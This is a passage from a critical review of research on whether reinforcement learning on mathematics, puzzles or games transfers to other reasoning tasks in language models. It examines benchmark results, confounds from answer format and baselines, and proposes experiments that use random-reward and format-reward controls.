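Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 of the untrained model's responses compared every pair of matches directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

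Sixteen responses from the untrained model are too few to show that such a strategy is new. If the model uses a strategy in 5% of its responses, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of the 16 will include it. Even a strategy used in 17% of responses has about a 5% chance of not appearing.

A second batch from the untrained model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. If the model used one strategy 70% of the time, another 20% and ten rare ones 1% each, 16 responses would contain about 3.5 strategies, close to the measured average. About 9% of the responses in a second batch would then follow a strategy absent from the first. Cheng and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 12.7%, if any, is due to training.

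### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues turn these observations into a model with two stages. Given a question x, the language model first chooses a strategy z and then produces an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Training on one question changes the choice of strategy on others, to the extent that the model represents the questions similarly. For a single training question, the rule is

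new P(z) ∝ old P(z) × (growth of z on the training question)ᶜ

where c measures the overlap between the two questions. If c is zero, training has no effect on the choice of strategy for the other question. With many training questions, the growth factors multiply.

Suppose a model has two strategies, writing a long derivation and replying briefly, and training doesn't change how well it carries out either one. Training on mathematics raises the share of derivations in mathematics from 20% to 80%, so the odds of a derivation rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If c is 0.5 for both physics and tool use, the odds in those subjects rise by a factor of 16^0.5 = 4, from 1:4 to 1:1.

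| Subject | Share of derivations | Accuracy with a derivation | Accuracy with a brief reply | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% → 80% | 80% | 30% | 40% → 70% |
| Physics | 20% → 50% | 70% | 30% | 38% → 50% |
| Tool use | 20% → 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% → 35% |

In physics, for example, accuracy rises from 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38% to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50%, although the model has learned no physics and no new strategy. The same shift lowers its accuracy on tool use by 15 points, because it now writes derivations when brief replies would be better. Another model with different starting habits could gain and lose on different subjects, as Gemma did.

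In this theory, a model trained for long enough keeps only the strategies that the training questions favour most, and loses its ability in subjects that depend on other strategies. Something like this happened on a programming question after Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The untrained model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first to save time. The trained model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow, even though its average accuracy on CodeContests had risen.

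The theory could also explain why SFT causes more forgetting. A question may have several valid strategies, and RL rewards any of them that the model tries, while SFT reinforces only the one in the demonstration. In a related finding, Hou and colleagues report that larger sets of mathematics solutions included more rare methods, and that models fine-tuned on these sets used those methods more often on general questions and succeeded with them more often.

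The two-stage model shows that changing the frequency of existing strategies is enough to produce transfer. It cannot show that this is what happened, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with some probability from the start, and so it rules out new ones. Unless someone measures the overlaps and the strategies that a particular test requires, the model is also compatible with almost any pattern of gains and losses on that test.

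### The BoxNet puzzles

BoxNet is the hardest result to explain as elicitation. In this puzzle, from *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2023), the solver has to plan the moves of robot arms in an area divided into cells so that every coloured box reaches its goal of the same colour. Neither training run included such puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 100 puzzles:

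| Attempts per puzzle | Qwen: before → after | Gemma: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% → 9.9% | 9.1% → 7.3% |
| 16 | 17.9% → 28.7% | 12.8% → 19.2% |
| 256 | 30.1% → 40.5% | 15.0% → 25.3% |
| 1,024 | 34.0% → 51.0% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

In most pass@k comparisons, extra attempts help the untrained model catch up with the trained one. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered its pass@1,024 from 90.0% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, however, the trained Qwen's lead over the untrained version grew from 6 points at one attempt to 17 at 1,024.

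The case for learning is that the untrained models could not solve these puzzles in 1,024 attempts at each. During training, Qwen made far fewer attempts at each mathematics problem, about 34 on average. Sampling luck is also unlikely to explain the improvement, at least for Gemma, which gained 14 puzzles and lost none. On one of the 14, its successes rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024. That puzzle has three boxes, one of which must first go to a neighbouring square. Cheng and colleagues compare one response from each model. The untrained model delivered only the red box, while the trained model delivered all three. Both plans were in the correct format, so formatting did not cause the untrained model's failure.

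On the elicitation reading, a model that fails a puzzle in all 1,024 attempts may still be able to solve it, because its true success rate could be as high as 0.29%. If training raised the rate on a puzzle from one in 5,000 to one in 500, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts would rise from 19% to 87%. Small increases like this across many puzzles could produce the whole gain in coverage. The two-stage model is also consistent with this explanation, since making a rare but valid strategy more common can widen coverage without adding a strategy.

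That argument is weaker for the puzzle that Gemma solved 749 times after training. Even if Gemma initially solved it 0.29% of the time, its odds of success rose more than 900-fold. But an untrained model that delivers one box and stops might only need an instruction to check that every box has arrived. Gemma had 1,011 successes across all 14 new puzzles, including these 749, so the other 13 remained difficult.

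"Learning" is a fair description of the BoxNet gain with the prompt and budget that Cheng and colleagues used. It is less clear what the models learned. The mathematics problems can't have taught them the rules of BoxNet, which were in the prompt, but may have taught them to follow a plan to the end. Testing the untrained models with better prompts, a worked example and many more attempts at the newly solved puzzles would show whether they could already do that.

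### Controls that the transfer studies lack

Neither Huan and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues trained a copy of the model with random rewards or with a reward for format alone, so their results cannot show how much of the transfer depended on rewarding correct answers in mathematics.

The missing format run matters most for the largest gains. CoQA scores a reply by how closely its words match a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score. A correct one-word answer inside a 17-word reply would score about 11%, close to the 11.8% Qwen scored before training. Learning to answer briefly could therefore account for much of Qwen's 41.8-point gain.

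The experiment by Hou and colleagues has a similar weakness. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 general tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, but three tests with low starting scores accounted for almost eight of those ten points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model's score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Models fine-tuned on some of the mathematics data scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would give, so the scores evidently depended on more than knowledge.

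The test questions may also have appeared in a model's pretraining data, because most of the benchmarks are public and several date from 2019. BoxNet is an exception, because the version Cheng and colleagues used belongs to a collection of programs that can generate new puzzles.

The coverage of model families is better. The survey by Huan and colleagues includes Llama and Mistral models, although their controlled experiment used only Qwen. Cheng and colleagues trained a pretrained Qwen and an instruction-tuned Gemma, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the starting stage. Training a pretrained Gemma and an instruction-tuned Qwen on the same problems would separate them.

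Training on something other than mathematics would also help. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the responses, improved programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. If that holds more widely, RL on almost any subject would produce some of the gains credited to mathematics. Other results suggest that the subject matters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the only training subject that helped on every other subject tested. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other subjects improved Qwen3-4B-Base somewhat in science but barely on logic problems and puzzles.

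## Training on puzzles and testing on mathematics

*When Domains Interact* also measured transfer to mathematics, and training on each of its four subjects improved mathematics scores. The researchers used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one subject, and tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The puzzle set mixed 36 other kinds of puzzle.

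| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6% → 66.3% | 10.7% → 19.6% | 21.3% → 30.3% | 2.1% → 5.9% |
| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 9.6% → 36.9% | 22.3% → 25.9% | 1.5% → 3.9% |
| Logic | 36.4% → 60.6% | 8.1% → 21.5% | 21.1% → 97.7% | 2.8% → 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 10.7% → 29.2% | 20.1% → 32.9% | 2.3% → 29.0% |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved MATH-500 scores by 94% as much as training on mathematics did. But some models improve at mathematics under almost any reward, even a random one. A gain in mathematics after puzzle training is therefore weak evidence of transfer from the puzzles, unless a control shows that the same training with an uninformative reward does not produce that gain.

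The baseline is also doubtful. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of training on games, measured the same untrained model at 73.4% on MATH-500, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* measured it at 71.1%. All four trained copies in the table scored below both figures. Elsewhere, *When Domains Interact* reports 82.8% for the copy trained on mathematics, so the scores in the table probably come from a stricter set-up. Measured from 73.4%, that copy gained about nine points rather than 26.

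The science scores have a similar problem. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but the model started at about 10%. In a later experiment, the researchers trained a copy on science, which raised its score to 38.3%, and then on mathematics, which lowered it to 25.4%. The model more likely changed how it answered than forgot that much science.

### Subjects that improve mainly with their own data

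Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the BoxNet experiment, found much the same pattern across more subject areas in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their Guru collection has 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model must predict a program's output or work out its input without running it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on problems from the same subject.

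They suggest that the difference depends on how much of each subject the model saw in pretraining. Qwen's developers trained it heavily on mathematics, programming and science, so RL on almost anything can bring out its abilities in those subjects. Where the model had seen little, RL has to teach the skill, which requires problems of the right kind. *When Domains Interact* offers the same hypothesis for its own results.

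The idea is plausible, but neither group could measure the exposure because Qwen's training data are secret. Differences in difficulty could also produce much of the same pattern. Within mathematics, training on other subjects raised MATH-500 and AMC scores much more than AIME 2024 scores. Scores on the tests with the lowest starting scores, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, barely changed unless the model trained on the same subject as the test.

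Training on Zebra puzzles may also have taught models how to present a solution, as well as how to find one. These puzzles ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house. The 7B model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4% on them, while three published models of the same size, trained mostly on mathematics or science, scored 1.0% or less. The scorer gives partial credit, so even a grid filled in at random would earn some. Scores so close to zero therefore suggest that the scorer could not read most of the three models' answers.

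To guard against this, the researchers continued each run until its scores levelled off and repeated the experiment with the 32B model, which follows instructions better. These steps make it less likely that format explains the whole pattern, but they don't measure how much of it format explains.

The pass@k results only partly fit the exposure hypothesis. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7B model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as expected if training had elicited an existing ability. On Zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the untrained ones did not. But the untrained 32B model never caught up on AIME either, although mathematics is supposed to be the well-covered subject.

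### A 20-point gain on hard mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report a larger effect on much harder problems. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT only on four kinds of grid puzzle, such as Bridges, in which the solver connects islands with the right number of bridges, and then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The share the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16.0% to 36.0%.

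The starting model solved none of the test puzzles, so the researchers began with SFT on correct puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then ran two versions of RL from that checkpoint. Both used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights each response as a whole instead of token by token, and one added a bonus for unusual solutions.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard: pass@1 | pass@32 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | pass@32 |
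|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After SFT | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After SFT and RL with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

On the hard set, SFT added seven points, ordinary RL added six more, and the bonus added another seven. On AIME 2025, SFT accounted for 39.1 points of the 42.7-point gain in pass@32. On an easier set of olympiad problems, SFT raised pass@32 from 33.9% to 72.0%, and neither version of RL changed it by more than a point. Most of the transfer to problems of ordinary competition difficulty therefore came from imitating a stronger model.

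The starting model's history suggests that imitating puzzle solutions restored some of the mathematical ability it had lost in earlier training. According to *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute built it from a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning, which scored 57.6% on AIME 2025. The developers then fine-tuned that model to give short, direct replies, using about 270,000 mathematics prompts and 160,000 logic puzzles along with much other data. The resulting model scored 7.2%. Imitating the puzzle solutions raised its score to 27.0%, less than half the earlier model's score.

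Maniparambil and colleagues trained a small classifier to label each passage of a response as, for example, computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Responses to OlymMATH-Hard averaged 2.8 labelled passages before SFT and 19.6 after, and hypotheses and backtracking appeared where there had been almost none. The researchers say puzzle SFT introduced a vocabulary of reasoning, but given where the model came from, it more likely restored one. They do say that the mathematical knowledge came from earlier training, and their claim to have used no mathematics covers only the stages they added.

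The effect of RL is harder to explain in this way, because both versions of RL started from the model produced by SFT, but it is also much less certain. Of 3,200 responses to the hard problems, 86 were correct after SFT, 91 after ordinary RL and 104 after RL with the bonus. The model was hardly more accurate, but its correct responses were spread over more problems.

The bonus is meant to have that effect. For each correct response, the researchers take the 100 tokens that the SFT model found least likely and average how improbable they were. They compare this score with those of the other correct responses to the same puzzle:

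z = (score − average score) / standard deviation, limited to the range from −2 to 2

bonus = 0.1 × z

An unusual correct solution therefore earns up to 0.2 extra, and a routine one loses up to 0.2. The aim was to preserve the model's tendency to change course. Ordinary RL had reduced backtracking on the hard problems from 0.41 instances per response to 0.08, and the bonus brought it back to 0.41.

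One of the hard problems asks for the minimum, over positive x, y and z, of

(2 + 5y)(3x + z)(x + 3y)(2z + 5) / (xyz)

On one problem, the model trained with ordinary RL found a lower bound for each of the four factors and multiplied the bounds to get 480. It wrote that the factors could not all equal their lower bounds at once, but answered 480 anyway. The model trained with the bonus first assumed that x, y and z were equal, which gives 784. It then checked that assumption, found it was wrong, and reached the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

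This kind of recovery was too rare to explain most of the bonus's effect. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other model did not, with 24 correct responses in 512 attempts. Only three of the 24 contained the patterns of hypothesis and backtracking the researchers were looking for.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two versions of RL. The two models differed on 25 problems, of which the one trained with the bonus solved 16 and the other solved nine. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The researchers also chose the checkpoint for the model with the bonus because it did best on mathematics, which slightly favours that model. The full rise from 16 problems solved to 36 is too large to be luck.

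None of the runs used a random reward or a reward for format alone as a control. Such a control matters here because Mao and colleagues found that random rewards also produced gains in OLMo 3.

### Counterexamples and the answer template

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false statements. The training used mathematics rather than puzzles, but they tested the model after each stage, which helps separate the effects of format from those of transfer.

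The dataset has 4,707 false statements, each made by removing one assumption from a theorem. For example, if a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly, its limit is continuous. Without "uniformly" this is false, and the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 are a counterexample. The model has to supply a counterexample, and a short program checks it. Training consisted of SFT on 1,000 of the statements, followed by GRPO with one of two rewards. One gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, and the other depended only on whether the proposed counterexample contradicted the conclusion. The table shows single-attempt scores, averaged over four training runs.

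| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL, partial credit | After RL, no partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| College mathematics questions from MMLU | 34% | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| Recognising true theorems | 27% | 0% | 33% | 66% |

SFT produced 42 of the 52 points gained on MATH-500. Zouak and colleagues attribute the low starting score largely to the model's failure to follow the answer template, which SFT corrected. The last row supports this explanation. Every statement in the SFT data was false, and afterwards the model offered counterexamples even to true theorems, so it seems unlikely that SFT had made it much better at mathematics.

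The researchers look for the real transfer in GSM8K, where the untrained model already presented its answers properly. SFT added nothing there, and RL added about five points. The second test is sensible, and five points is a more believable estimate than 52, but it could still be too high. When asked about true theorems, the untrained model ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of them. If it also left some GSM8K answers unfinished, RL may have raised the score by making it finish them. Counting the complete answers before and after training would show how often that happened.

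Even the final MATH-500 score is not high for this family. Alibaba made the finished model, Qwen3-4B, from Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 73.4% in *SPIRAL* with no further training.

### Games, logic puzzles and their controls

In *SPIRAL*, a model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The winner's responses earn a reward of 1 and the loser's −1. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its MATH-500 score rose by only 4.8 points because the researchers used a fair baseline.

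Training on Kuhn poker alone produced nine-tenths of the average gain. Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach habits useful in mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. A language model that labelled the responses found case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. So the habits occur in both the games and mathematics, but the trained model could have had them before it played any games.

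Among the other models, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points, and OctoThinker-8B-Base, a Llama model with extra mid-training on mathematics, gained 8.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for reasoning gained 1.4. The gains were largest in models that had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but had not been fine-tuned to use it, as we would expect if the gains came from elicitation.

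Liu and colleagues are unusual in trying to rule out an effect like that of random rewards. When they trained the model against an opponent that moved at random, the model's performance collapsed. But a random opponent does not make the reward random, because good play still wins more often. They also trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which brought smaller gains than self-play. At step 16, the model was winning none of those games, so at first it had little to learn from. A better control would keep the self-play and decide the winner of each game by coin toss. Self-play already produces a win rate of about 50%, so the model would be rewarded almost as often as before, and only the link between reward and good play would be removed.

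In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on the video game Snake and on a task of judging how far an object has turned between two pictures. The model improved more on visual mathematics questions than a model that other researchers had trained on mathematics. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation task helped more with questions about angles and lengths. A general repair of the answer format would not obviously produce that difference, so it is better evidence of transfer than the overall gain. However, the prompts for Snake included mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to each apple, so the model was practising some mathematics as it played.

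Other work has also tried to improve mathematical reasoning by training on logic puzzles. Maniparambil and colleagues point out that *Enigmata*, which trained on a large set of puzzles, also included mathematics in both SFT and RL. They say that *Logic-RL* and *LogicPuzzleRL* trained on puzzles alone but mainly reported single-attempt accuracy, on tests no harder than AIME 2024, so it is unclear whether coverage grew.

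| Study | Models from outside the Qwen family | Closest thing to a control |
|---|---|---|
| *When Domains Interact* | none | training on each of the other subjects |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | none | a larger model, and runs continued until scores levelled off |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | OLMo 3 only | a test between SFT and RL |
| Zouak and colleagues | Gemma, for counterexamples and true theorems | a test between SFT and RL, and GSM8K |
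| *SPIRAL* | two Llama models | random and fixed opponents, and SFT on recorded games |
| *Play to Generalize* | none | a model trained on mathematics |

None of the comparisons in the last column used a reward unrelated to how well the model had done.

### A comparison that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would train three copies of one model on the same puzzles for the same number of steps, each with a different reward. The first would be rewarded for correct solutions, the second for any readable answer, and the third at random, about as often as the first. A fourth copy would train on mathematics to show how much improvement was possible. The researchers would compare all four with a fair baseline for the untrained model.

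Suppose the untrained model scores 40% with a poor prompt and 72% with a good one. After puzzle training, it scores 74% with random rewards, 76% with format rewards and 79% with rewards for correct answers. A paper that gave only the 40% and 79% scores would report a gain of 39 points, though just three of those points would depend on solving the puzzles correctly.

If SFT comes before RL, it needs its own control. In the experiment with OLMo 3, the researchers could fine-tune another copy on the same DeepSeek model's solutions to questions that involve neither puzzles nor mathematics, with the solutions equally long. If AIME scores rose just as much, the gain would have come from the style of reasoning rather than the puzzles.

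The tests should use new problems, and more of them than the 100 in OlymMATH-Hard. If two models disagreed on a quarter of the problems, as the two RL versions did, a test would need about 400 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points between them. Each reward also needs several training runs, because results with random rewards vary so much. At least one of the models should be a kind that does not usually gain from random rewards.

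If correct rewards still produced better results, something about solving puzzles would have helped with mathematics. Training could have taught the model a new skill or, as in the two-stage model, made it more likely to use strategies it already had. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same further tests of the untrained model as for the BoxNet puzzles.
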